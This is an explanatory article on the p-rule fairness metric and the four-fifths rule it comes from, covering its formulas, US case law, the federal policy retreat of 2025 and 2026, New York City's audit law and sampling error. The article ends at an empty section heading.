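# The p-rule for disparate impact: the four-fifths rule behind it, how a threshold is enforced, and what capping it does to optimisation

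## What the p-rule measures

The p-rule is a number from 0 to 1 that compares how often two groups receive a decision they want, such as a job offer or a loan. A value of 1 means both groups receive it equally often, and 0.5 means one group receives it half as often as the other. Machine learning researchers use the p-rule to check programs that sort people into "approve" and "reject". They borrowed the idea from US employment law, where, since the 1970s, officials have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring procedure may be harming a group.

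The *favourable outcome* is the decision people want. The *protected group* is the group a fairness rule is meant to protect, for example women or a racial minority, and the *unprotected group* is the group it is compared with. Some papers call these groups "sensitive" and "non-sensitive". The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. In an example from New York City's *Definitions* for its rules on automated hiring tools, 100 Hispanic women apply for a position and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%.

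Write q₁ and q₂ for the selection rates of the two groups. Then

p-rule = min(q₁, q₂) / max(q₁, q₂)

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 unprotected applicants and 21 of 50 protected ones. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the p-rule is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. That is below the usual *threshold* of 0.8, the lowest value that a user of the measure will accept. If the lender approved 24 protected applicants, their rate would be 0.48 and the ratio exactly 0.8, and 30 approvals would bring the ratio to 1.

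The p stands for a percentage. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) divides q₁ by q₂ and q₂ by q₁, takes the smaller result, and requires it to be at least p/100. The smaller result has the lower rate on top, so this matches the formula above. With p set to 80, the condition is the 80%-rule. With p set to 100, it is *demographic parity*, or equal selection rates across groups. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies an open-source fairness toolkit, defines demographic parity as statistical independence between the prediction and group membership, so knowing a person's group does not change the estimate of their chance of selection. A ratio of 1 is the same condition except when a system selects nobody, because the rates are then equal but the ratio is zero divided by zero.

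### Relatives of the formula, and their names

Many authors use a one-sided ratio, the protected group's rate divided by the other group's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) does this and counts a ratio of 0.8 or less as a failure. For the lender above, this ratio is also 0.70. If the two groups' rates are swapped, so that the protected applicants have the 0.60, the one-sided ratio becomes 0.60 / 0.42 = 1.43 and passes, while the p-rule stays at 0.70 and fails. Someone who wants to guard one particular group against disadvantage may therefore prefer the one-sided form. However, as Žliobaitė (2015) points out in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, it runs from 0 to infinity with parity at 1, so equal disparities in opposite directions are not equally far from parity. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets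 of Disparate Impact*, compare the one-sided ratio with two limits, 4/5 and 5/4. Since 5/4 is 1 divided by 4/5, this gives the same verdicts as a p-rule with a threshold of 0.8, and it also shows which group is behind, which the p-rule does not.

With more than two groups, someone has to choose which selection rates to compare. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. New York City's rules do the same and call the result the *impact ratio*. For example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports selection rates of 58.3% for white, 56.8% for Hispanic or Latino, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants in assessments by the hiring-software company pymetrics. Dividing the last three by 58.3% gives impact ratios of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.90. The natural extension of the p-rule to several groups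 is the lowest rate divided by the highest, which is 0.90 here. Fairlearn computes this as the "demographic parity ratio".

Feldman and colleagues instead choose one group as the default and compare every other group with it. Suppose the default group has a rate of 0.50 and two others have rates of 0.45 and 0.60. The lowest ratio to the default is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, which meets the usual threshold of 0.80. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which falls below it.

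The result also depends on how finely people are divided into groups. New York City's *Bias Audit* rules include an example audit of 2,571 applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.979 when applicants are split by sex, 0.84 when they are split by race and ethnicity, and 0.789, below the four-fifths threshold, when they are split by both. That last ratio is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Seventeen people is a small group, and the rules let an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does.

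Personnel psychologists use the term *adverse impact ratio*. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) defines it as one subgroup's selection rate divided by another's and shortens it to "AI ratio", where "AI" stands for "adverse impact".

The most confusing name for the ratio is "disparate impact", which many computer scientists use. In US law, *disparate impact* is the doctrine on practices that are neutral on their face, such as a diploma requirement, but fall harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. Plaintiffs need not prove intent. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their protected characteristic, and Gastwirth (1992) notes in *Employment Discrimination* that proof of a discriminatory motive is critical in such cases. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe the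 metric as an "imperfect synecdoche" of the four-fifths rule, the guideline behind the 0.8, and distinguish it from a legal finding of disparate impact. A low ratio does not by itself establish such a finding, because the employer may still show that business necessity justifies the practice.

### A ratio or a difference

The obvious alternative to the ratio is the difference between the two selection rates, which Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used as a discrimination score. Early work on fair machine learning mostly followed them. Both measures agree on what perfect equality is, but they can disagree about how unfair unequal rates are. *Prior Signal Editing for Graph Filter Posterior Fairness Constraints* (Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two pairs of rates. Rates of 0.8 and 0.6 and rates of 0.4 and 0.3 both give a ratio of 0.75, but the differences are 0.2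 and 0.1, so the second system is twice as fair when measured by the difference.

Krasanakis and colleagues rank the members of a network by score, and they can interpret the scores as probabilities only up to an unknown constant factor. They prefer the ratio of the two groups' rates to the difference because this constant cancels from the ratio but scales the difference. A more general argument for the ratio is that the difference is bound to be small when a favourable outcome is rare. With hiring rates of 2% and 1%, the difference is one percentage point, although members of one group are twice as likely to get a job as members of the other.

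Žliobaitė, by contrast, advises against ratios altogether, based on a simulation. Žliobaitė generated sets of 10,000 records with random scores, then took a chosen share of the records and reassigned group labels within it so that the unprotected group held all the highest scores. That share served as the true level of discrimination. Averaged over 100 runs, the ratios varied widely with the proportions in the data. When 10% of people received the favourable outcome and 90% belonged to the protected group, the ratios indicated heavy discrimination even when there was almost none. The plain difference also failed when 90% were selected and 90% were protected, staying near zero even when discrimination was close to its maximum.

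Žliobaitė therefore recommends a *normalised difference*, which divides the difference by the largest one possible given the number of favourable outcomes and the sizes of the groups. The lender above approved 81 of 150 applicants. The difference would have been largest, at 0.81, if all 81 approvals had gone to the 100 unprotected applicants. The actual difference is 0.18, so the normalised difference is 0.18 / 0.81, or about 0.22.

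The simulation is less decisive than it looks, because the normalised difference succeeds as a result of how Žliobaitė defined the true level. Mixing a share of fully sorted records with random ones produces, on average, that share of the largest possible difference, which is what the normalised difference recovers. This does not affect the warning about low selection rates, which concerns how quickly a ratio changes when its denominator is small.

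### Which outcome to count

Differences have a clear advantage over ratios because they are the same size whether one counts acceptances or rejections. With hiring rates of 2% and 1%, the p-rule is 0.5, but the lower rejection rate divided by the higher, 98% over 99%, is about 0.99. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, but the rejection rates are much larger, so their ratio is closer to 1.

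| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Lawyers have fought over whether to compare rates of the favourable or the unfavourable outcome. In 1985 the Illinois Department of Employment Security planned layoffs concentrated in its Chicago offices, where many of its Black employees worked. Its equal opportunity officer compared layoff rates and found an adverse impact, then suggested comparing retention rates, and the director agreed. The Seventh Circuit's *Council 31 v. Ward* (1992) gives the figures for the whole year. The department laid off 8.6% of its Black staff and 3.0% of its white staff, a ratio of 0.35. It retained 91.4% and 97.0%, a ratio of 0.94. The court remarked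 that this "number-juggling had no substantive content", but it did not choose between the two calculations and left the lower court to decide which method of proof suited the case.

Gastwirth used the same case to show how insensitive the retention ratio can be. The department laid off 217 people. If all of them had been among its 1,512 Black employees, 86% of the Black staff would have kept their jobs, compared with 100% of the white staff. The ratio would have been 0.86, above the four-fifths threshold.

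The convention in machine learning is to count the favourable outcome, and the federal guidelines likewise use the rates at which people qualify. This makes the p-rule more sensitive for hiring, where most applicants fail, than it would be if it counted rejections. For layoffs, counting the favourable outcome is less sensitive than counting dismissals, because nearly everyone keeps their job. A p-rule of 0.94 for layoffs is therefore not reassuring, since one group's dismissal rate can still be several times another's.

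In lending, as in layoffs, the p-rule depends on which outcome is counted. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports on a model that predicts default for loans from the online lender Lending Club. The model flagged the lowest income quartile 2.778 times as often as the highest, and a ratio above 1 here disadvantages the poorer group. Yet it flagged under 4% of every quartile. If the researchers had counted the people it did not flag, every rate would have been above 96%, and the p-rule would have been at least 0.96.

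### What the formula leaves out

The p-rule depends only on the ratio of two rates, so it doesn't show how high those rates are, and systems that differ in important ways can share the same value. When the same researchers applied a fairness constraint to the Lending Club model's outputs, the ratio fell from 2.778 to 0.973, almost exact parity. But the share of borrowers the model flagged rose to about 40% in every quartile, roughly double the 20% who had actually defaulted, and the model flagged low-income borrowers far more often than before.

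The p-rule also leaves out applicants' qualifications. Žliobaitė notes that measures of this kind are suitable only when everybody in the population is equally qualified for the favourable outcome, and recommends grouping people with similar qualifications before comparing rates. Suppose that 60 of the lender's 100 unprotected applicants and 21 of its 50 protected ones would repay. A lender with perfect foresight, who approves exactly those applicants, gets a p-rule of 0.70 and fails the four-fifths rule. A lender who approves the same 60 unprotected applicants and picks 30 protected ones at random gets a p-rule of 1, although on average only 12 or 13 of those 30 would repay.

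Whether the first lender is treating anyone unfairly depends on why the repayment rates differ and whether the records of who repaid are reliable. Zafar and colleagues argue that proportional outcomes may help to correct the bias where past decisions were biased against a group, but that the p-rule can mislead where reliable records show which decisions were right, because those records may explain unequal rates. Briscoe and Gebremedhin make the same criticism with a legal example. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because of the racial gap in who passed, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had done well. In a small example that Briscoe and Gebremedhin model on the case, using the test gives a ratio of 0.38, while discarding it promotes nobody, which they score as 1, or no bias.

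The p-rule doesn't reflect errors either, for the same reason. The second lender rejects many protected applicants who would have repaid, but no unprotected applicants who would have. A stricter criterion, *equalized odds*, would detect this because it requires both true positive rates (the share of people who merit the favourable outcome and receive it) and false positive rates (the share who do not merit it but receive it anyway) to be equal across groups. Computing either rate requires a record of who merited the outcome, which lenders and employers often lack, particularly for people they turned away. The p-rule needs only the decisions and the group labels, which partly explains its appeal.

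The p-rule compares approval rates, so it does not reflect group sizes. Approving 21 of 50 protected applicants gives the same rate, 0.42, as approving 2,100 of 5,000. If the unprotected rate is 0.60, the ratio is 0.70 in both cases. One more approval would raise the ratio to 0.73 for the smaller group but leave it at 0.70, to two decimal places, for the larger one.

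## Where the four-fifths rule comes from and where it stands

### Griggs, and a committee in California

The four-fifths rule grew out of a dispute over employment tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also lets employers use professionally developed ability tests, so long as they do not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Some employers took this to mean that any professional test was lawful if they did not intend to exclude anyone. The EEOC disagreed, and issued its first guidelines on testing in 1966. It considered intent irrelevant. If a test screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants, the employer had to show that it fairly measured or predicted job performance. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the notice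 that made the four-fifths rule common federal policy, recounts this history.

The Supreme Court sided with the agency in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company, a North Carolina electricity producer, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. In the state's 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. The Court also cited an EEOC case in which 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a similar set of tests, a ratio of 0.10. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the justices held that Title VII barred the requirements anyway, because neither was significantly related to job performance. The gaps were so wide that the Court did not need to decide how large a disparity must be before an employer has to justify it.

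The 80% threshold came from California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of testing specialists, the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, and in October 1972 it published guidelines based on their work. The key passage, quoted in Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, set two conditions for what the committee called adverse effect. The difference between the groups' rejection rates had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the protected group's acceptance rate had to be below 80% of the other group's. The threshold therefore began as a protection for employers, because even a statistically significant gap did not count as adverse effect if the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80% of the other group's.

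There is little record of why the committee chose 80%. Biddle reports that some members wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they settled in the middle. This account is a recollection recorded long afterwards, and it does not link the number to hiring data or to a theory of how much inequality is tolerable.

### The 1978 Guidelines

By the end of 1976 the federal government had two conflicting sets of testing guidelines, one from the EEOC and one from the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission. The Carter administration pushed the four agencies to agree. They published a draft in December 1977, received comments from more than 200 organisations and individuals, and issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures on 25 August 1978.

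The four-fifths rule comes from section 4D of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, cited here from the Labor Department's copy in the Code of Federal Regulations. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. In 1978 the agencies described this as a practical "rule of thumb" for keeping their own attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination.

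Some employers and professionals had objected to the four-fifths rule because they wanted a test of statistical significance instead, while some civil rights groups thought it would permit some unlawful discrimination. The agencies answered the first group that most employers do not hire or promote enough people in most jobs for significance tests to be the main measure, that courts had found adverse impact without such tests, and that people make many everyday decisions on information that would not pass them. They gave the civil rights groups no separate answer, beyond saying that the rule does not define discrimination and does not apply in every case. Their discussion of the rule also gave no reason for choosing four-fifths over three-quarters or nine-tenths.

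Section 4D has exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If an employer hires 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, but two different decisions would make the rates equal. Officials may then look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If a national employer accepts 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance in groups that large, so the dispute would be about whether five percentage points matter in practice.

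The other exceptions concern who applies. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 white applicants and 10 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 1. It then runs a recruiting campaign in Black neighbourhoods, and the next year it hires 18 of 50 Black applicants and again 50 of 100 white applicants. It has hired almost twice as many Black workers, but their selection rate has dropped to 36% and the ratio to 0.72. Section 4D lets officials discount a ratio that special recruiting has lowered. It also lets them discount a high ratio if the employer's conduct has discouraged members of a group from applying, since selection rates don't count people who never applied.

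Officials therefore had to know a good deal about an employer before they could interpret its ratio. If an employer had not kept the required records, officials could infer adverse impact from that failure, provided the employer also had fewer members of a group in a job than the relevant labor market would suggest.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The ratio matters only at the start of a lawsuit. Congress wrote the steps of a disparate-impact case into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets them out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

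First, a worker who sues must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact; an imbalanced workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that mostly nonwhite employees did the cannery jobs and mostly white employees did the rest. The Supreme Court ruled that this comparison could not support their case because it did not isolate a hiring practice that had produced the pattern.

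If the worker succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Under the 1978 Guidelines, employers usually do this through *validation*, which means showing that test scores correlate with later job performance, that the test samples the work itself (a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job demands, such as leadership. *Wards Cove* had required employers only to produce evidence of a business justification, leaving the worker to disprove it. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991.

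An employer who proves business necessity can still lose if, at the third step, the worker shows that an equally effective practice with less disparate impact exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. That practice can be a different use of the same test. The 1978 notice distinguishes between using scores to screen out people unlikely to be able to do the job, to sort applicants into bands, and to hire from the top score down. The agencies expected banding and ranking to have a greater adverse effect than screening. If a pass mark identifies capable workers as well as ranking does, a worker can argue for the pass mark.

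An employer with a ratio of 0.90 can still lose if the court accepts other evidence of a disparity at the first step and the employer cannot justify the practice at the second.

### What courts have made of the rule

In 1978 the agencies left open whether the law let an employer offset a discriminatory test by hiring more minority applicants afterwards. Employers argued that only the "bottom line", the overall result, should count. Employee representatives replied that the law protects individuals, so hiring some minority applicants does not excuse discriminating against others. The agencies said they would usually not spend enforcement resources on an employer whose overall process had no adverse impact, but that a rejected individual could still go to court.

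In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employer cannot defend a test with disparate impact by showing that the affected group did better in the final promotions. A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the white candidates (13.5%). The Court reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and the test had denied that opportunity to the Black candidates who failed it. The dissenting justices thought this confused disparate impact with disparate treatment. They argued that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so the group's overall result should decide whether there is any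 impact.

The figures in *Teal* show that a single p-rule for a whole system can miss a disparity in one part of it. The one-sided ratio for promotions is 1.70, which suggests no problem for Black candidates. The symmetric p-rule is 0.59, with white candidates as the disadvantaged group. But the written test, taken alone, fell short of four-fifths with Black candidates as the disadvantaged group.

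In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that disparate-impact analysis can apply to discretionary decisions as well as to tests. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had applied for four supervisory posts, all of which went to white candidates chosen on the subjective judgment of white supervisors. In a part of the opinion supported by only four justices, Justice O'Connor noted that critics had attacked the four-fifths standard on technical grounds and that courts had used it only as a rule of thumb. The same four justices declined to adopt any other number, observing that courts had generally judged case by case whether a disparity was substantial enough.

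Lower courts have found disparate impact even where the ratio was well above four-fifths. The Boston police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years more than 99% of white officers and cadets passed, compared with more than 98% of Black officers and cadets. The ratio is about 0.99, because when nearly everyone passes, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails much more often. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit nonetheless held that the plaintiffs had shown a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant, and it refused to let the four-fifths rule defeat the claim at that stage.

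Memphis deliberately lowered the passing mark on a written test for promotion to police lieutenant until the pass rates satisfied the four-fifths rule. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit still upheld a finding of disparate impact, because other statistical tests showed a significant gap between the groups.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

The larger threat to the rule has come from the government that wrote it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order's objection, reported in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, is that such liability creates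 a nearly insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination.

The EEOC has since decided to stop investigating disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green recounts in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only member appointed by a Democratic president, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of hiring software that may be biased. The agency had already removed its advice on such software, *Title VII and AI* (2023), from its website in January 2025. That document explained how employers could apply the four-fifths rule to algorithmic selection tools and warned that the test was only a rule of thumb.

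On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the 1978 Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. Its opinion does not mention the four-fifths rule. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who face liability for unequal results have reason to make decisions by race to avoid it. It also argues that the government may not push employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do. It therefore reads Title VII as covering only practices that indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that correlates test scores with job performance.

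The burden is real, and it gives employers a motive to fix the ratio instead of defending the test. But the office's remedy would do much more than reduce that burden. Courts would presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, and would allow liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. In *Griggs*, the case that founded the doctrine, the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's diploma requirement and intelligence test despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The office answers that the case still involved a serious risk of intent, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair description of the company, but it is harder to reconcile with the Court's statement that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and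 "not simply the motivation".

The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring advises employers that they can still face liability for disparate impact because the opinion lacks the force of law. But federal agencies have acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, announced in a news release that it was removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations while still requiring agencies to use job-related selection methods. NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* that the change took effect on 31 July, and expects it to have little practical effect on private employers.

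Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) describes two separate EEOC plans, one to rescind the interpretive portions of the Guidelines, which include section 4D, and one to rescind the duty to keep records. The EEOC gave only one reason for the first plan, that the Guidelines predate the 1991 Act. Its July agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In October the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. As of 6 December 2026 the final rule does not appear to have been published, which would leave section 4D formally in the EEOC's regulations.

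Publication would have less effect than the headlines suggest. The EEOC wrote in its agenda entry, quoted in the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. The Labor Department's copy was still on the books in June 2026, but it had mainly been used to enforce an executive order on federal contractors that the government has revoked. Workers can still bring private suits under Title VII, and state agencies can still enforce the law. Courts never treated four-fifths as binding, so they can continue to use it as a rough guide or ignore it.

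Employers may miss the rest of the Guidelines more than the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review points out that they would lose the official method for proving business necessity but could still be sued and have to prove it. In a policy brief, SIOP (2025), the professional society of the psychologists who design selection tests, argues for keeping that method. It cites research in which well-designed, validated selection procedures raised productivity by 20% to 50%. Its members benefit from demand for validation, and the figures describe the value of good tests, which employers can keep using without any guideline. Losing the record-keeping duty would affect the p-rule more directly, because if an employer does not record applicants' race and sex, neither it nor anyone suing it can compute the ratio.

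### New York City's published ratios

While federal agencies were withdrawing from the ratio, New York City was requiring employers to publish it. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results, including the impact ratios. They must also notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio and leaves readers to apply the 0.8 threshold themselves, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 is lawful under it once the employer has published the figure.

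Many tools give a score and leave the selection to a recruiter. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This can make a tool look fairer than it is when employers use it to pick a few top candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants, that includes about 6.0% of the first group and 4.0% of the second, a ratio of 0.66.

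For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software assists a decision substantially enough to be covered, and outsiders cannot see how it made that choice. The title refers to this uncertainty. The public ratios therefore come from employers that concluded the law applied to them and chose to post the results, and there is no reason to think that these employers are typical.

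For *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who work on these audits. They reported that the law left key terms unclear, including what counts as a covered tool and who counts as an independent auditor, and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Enforcement has not made up for these problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

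### How a screening aid became a definition

Computer scientists took up the ratio in the 2010s, when they wanted a legal idea of discrimination that a program could check. Feldman and colleagues made the 80% rule their formal definition of disparate impact, and Zafar and colleagues built a constraint on classifiers around it. Software then spread "disparate impact" as a name for the ratio. AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, has a function by that name that returns the ratio of two groups' selection rates. Developers can use it on loan decisions or school admissions as well as hiring, although the 1978 Guidelines cover only employment decisions, and only with respect to race, sex and ethnicity.

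Watkins and Chen object to this usage in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. They distinguish the metric from a legal finding and argue that building it into software changed how people act on the ratio. Officials had reason to look closer at an employer with a ratio of 0.75 and would generally move on from one with 0.85. A developer may conclude that a model with a ratio of 0.75 has to change and that one with 0.85 is fair, but the Guidelines support neither conclusion. Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim have made a related criticism of hiring software that vendors tune to pass the rule.

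A developer could reasonably defend measuring the ratio by arguing that no program can compute business necessity from a table of decisions, and that a crude check is better than none. That argument does not justify calling the result disparate impact, or treating 0.8 as the point where a duty ends.

A program that checks only whether the ratio reaches 0.8 ignores the exceptions in section 4D. It will fail an employer who hired 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, and pass one who accepted 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. An official applying section 4D could reasonably dismiss the first case and investigate the second.

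## How reliably a sample shows the ratio

A p-rule computed from a set of past decisions is exact for those decisions. If a lender approved 60 of 100 unprotected applicants and 21 of 50 protected ones, the ratio is 0.70. But auditors and developers usually want to know how the same system will treat future applicants, and for that purpose the ratio is only an estimate. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) make this distinction in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. They say that an employer who uses a selection test on only one set of applicants does not need a significance test, but one who plans to keep using it has to ask how much of the gap came from chance.

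### The margin of error

Suppose a system's true selection rates, over an unlimited number of similar applicants, are a for one group and b for the other. If a sample includes n_a people from the first group, that group's observed rate has a variance of a(1 − a)/n_a across samples. The ratio of the two observed rates has a lopsided distribution, because it cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit. Statisticians therefore often work with the ratio's natural logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction and makes the distribution closer to a bell curve.

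The variance of the logarithm of an observed rate is approximately (1 − a)/(n_a·a). The two groups vary independently, so their variances add, and the standard error of the log ratio is

SE = √( (1 − a)/(n_a·a) + (1 − b)/(n_b·b) )

About 95% of samples give a log ratio within 1.96 standard errors (SE) of the true log ratio. The sample ratio itself then falls between the true ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) and the true ratio multiplied by e^(1.96 × SE).

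If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.4, their ratio is exactly 0.8. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.5/50 + 0.6/40) = √0.025, or 0.158, and the 95% range for the sample ratio is about 0.59 to 1.09. A system exactly at the four-fifths threshold can therefore appear to fall well below it or to slightly favour the protected group. With 1,000 people per group the range is about 0.73 to 0.88, and with 10,000 it is about 0.78 to 0.83.

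The true rates are unknown in practice, so an analyst puts the observed rates into the formula. This gives a 95% *confidence interval*, meaning that over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true ratio. For the lender, the interval runs from 0.49 to 1.01.

The number of people selected, n_a·a in the formula, matters more than the number who applied. With rates of 5% and 4% and 1,000 people per group, the range is 0.53 to 1.20, wider than for 100 people per group at rates of 50% and 40%. In New York City's example audit, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio was 0.789. Even if the comparison group's rate were known exactly, the range would be roughly 0.45 to 1.39.

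### The four-fifths rule as a test

The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. The result is the same whether an employer selects 4 of 10 applicants from one group and 6 of 10 from another, or 400 of 1,000 and 600 of 1,000. Statisticians began measuring two kinds of error soon after the agencies adopted the rule. False alarms occur when the rule flags a procedure that treats the groups alike, and misses occur when it passes one that does not.

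Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated the rates of false alarms and misses for samples from two and three groups over a range of true passing rates, and found that both were large in many situations. In the same issue of *Management Science*, Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, computed exact error probabilities for an employer that fixes the number of hires in advance. According to a later review, *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), Boardman reached similar conclusions, and Greenberg found a false-alarm rate above the conventional 5% with no dramatic fall in misses to make up for it.

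Suppose two groups of 100 people both have a true selection rate of 50%. A chance gap in either direction pulls the p-rule below 1, so the average sample gives a p-rule of about 0.90, and about 11% of samples give one below 0.8. If the true rates are both 5%, about 25% of samples fall below 0.8 even with 1,000 people in each group. A true ratio below 0.8 can also often go undetected. With true rates of 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, about 22% of samples of 100 people per group still reach 0.8.

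Comparing more groups produces more false alarms, because the analyst chooses the highest and lowest rates after seeing them all. Greenberg also calculated, for up to ten groups with equal true rates, how many applicants each group would need before the expected lowest rate reached four-fifths of the expected highest. With ten groups of 100 people, each with a true rate of 50%, the expected lowest and highest rates are about 42% and 58%, a ratio of 0.73. It takes about 190 people per group to raise that ratio to 0.8.

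Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated a process closer to real hiring, in which employers selected in two stages from pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants with varying shares of minority applicants. In their first study the groups had identical score distributions, so every violation of the rule was a false alarm. When 12% of 200 applicants were from the minority and employers passed 30% or 10% of applicants on each measure, the rule raised a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time.

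Those numbers are less surprising given that 12% of 200 is only 24 minority applicants. If an employer hires 10% of majority applicants and each minority applicant also has a 10% chance of being hired, the ratio reaches 0.8 only if the employer hires at least two of the 24. The chance that it hires one or none is about 29%.

In their second study, Roth and colleagues simulated groups whose average scores differed by as much as employers see in practice. An employer that used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview broke the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. The groups really did score differently, so these violations were not statistical false alarms. The rule detected a real gap in selection rates, but it could not show whether the test measured something the job needed or was itself unfair.

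One common safeguard is to recalculate the ratio as if the employer had hired one more minority applicant and one fewer majority applicant. Suppose it hired 18 of 176 majority applicants and 1 of 24 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.41. Moving one hire gives 17 of 176 and 2 of 24, which raises the ratio to 0.86, above the 0.8 threshold. A result that one hire can reverse this easily is unreliable. Roth and colleagues also ran a significance test whenever the rule indicated adverse impact, which removed many of the false alarms in moderately sized samples.

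### Where the rule and a significance test disagree

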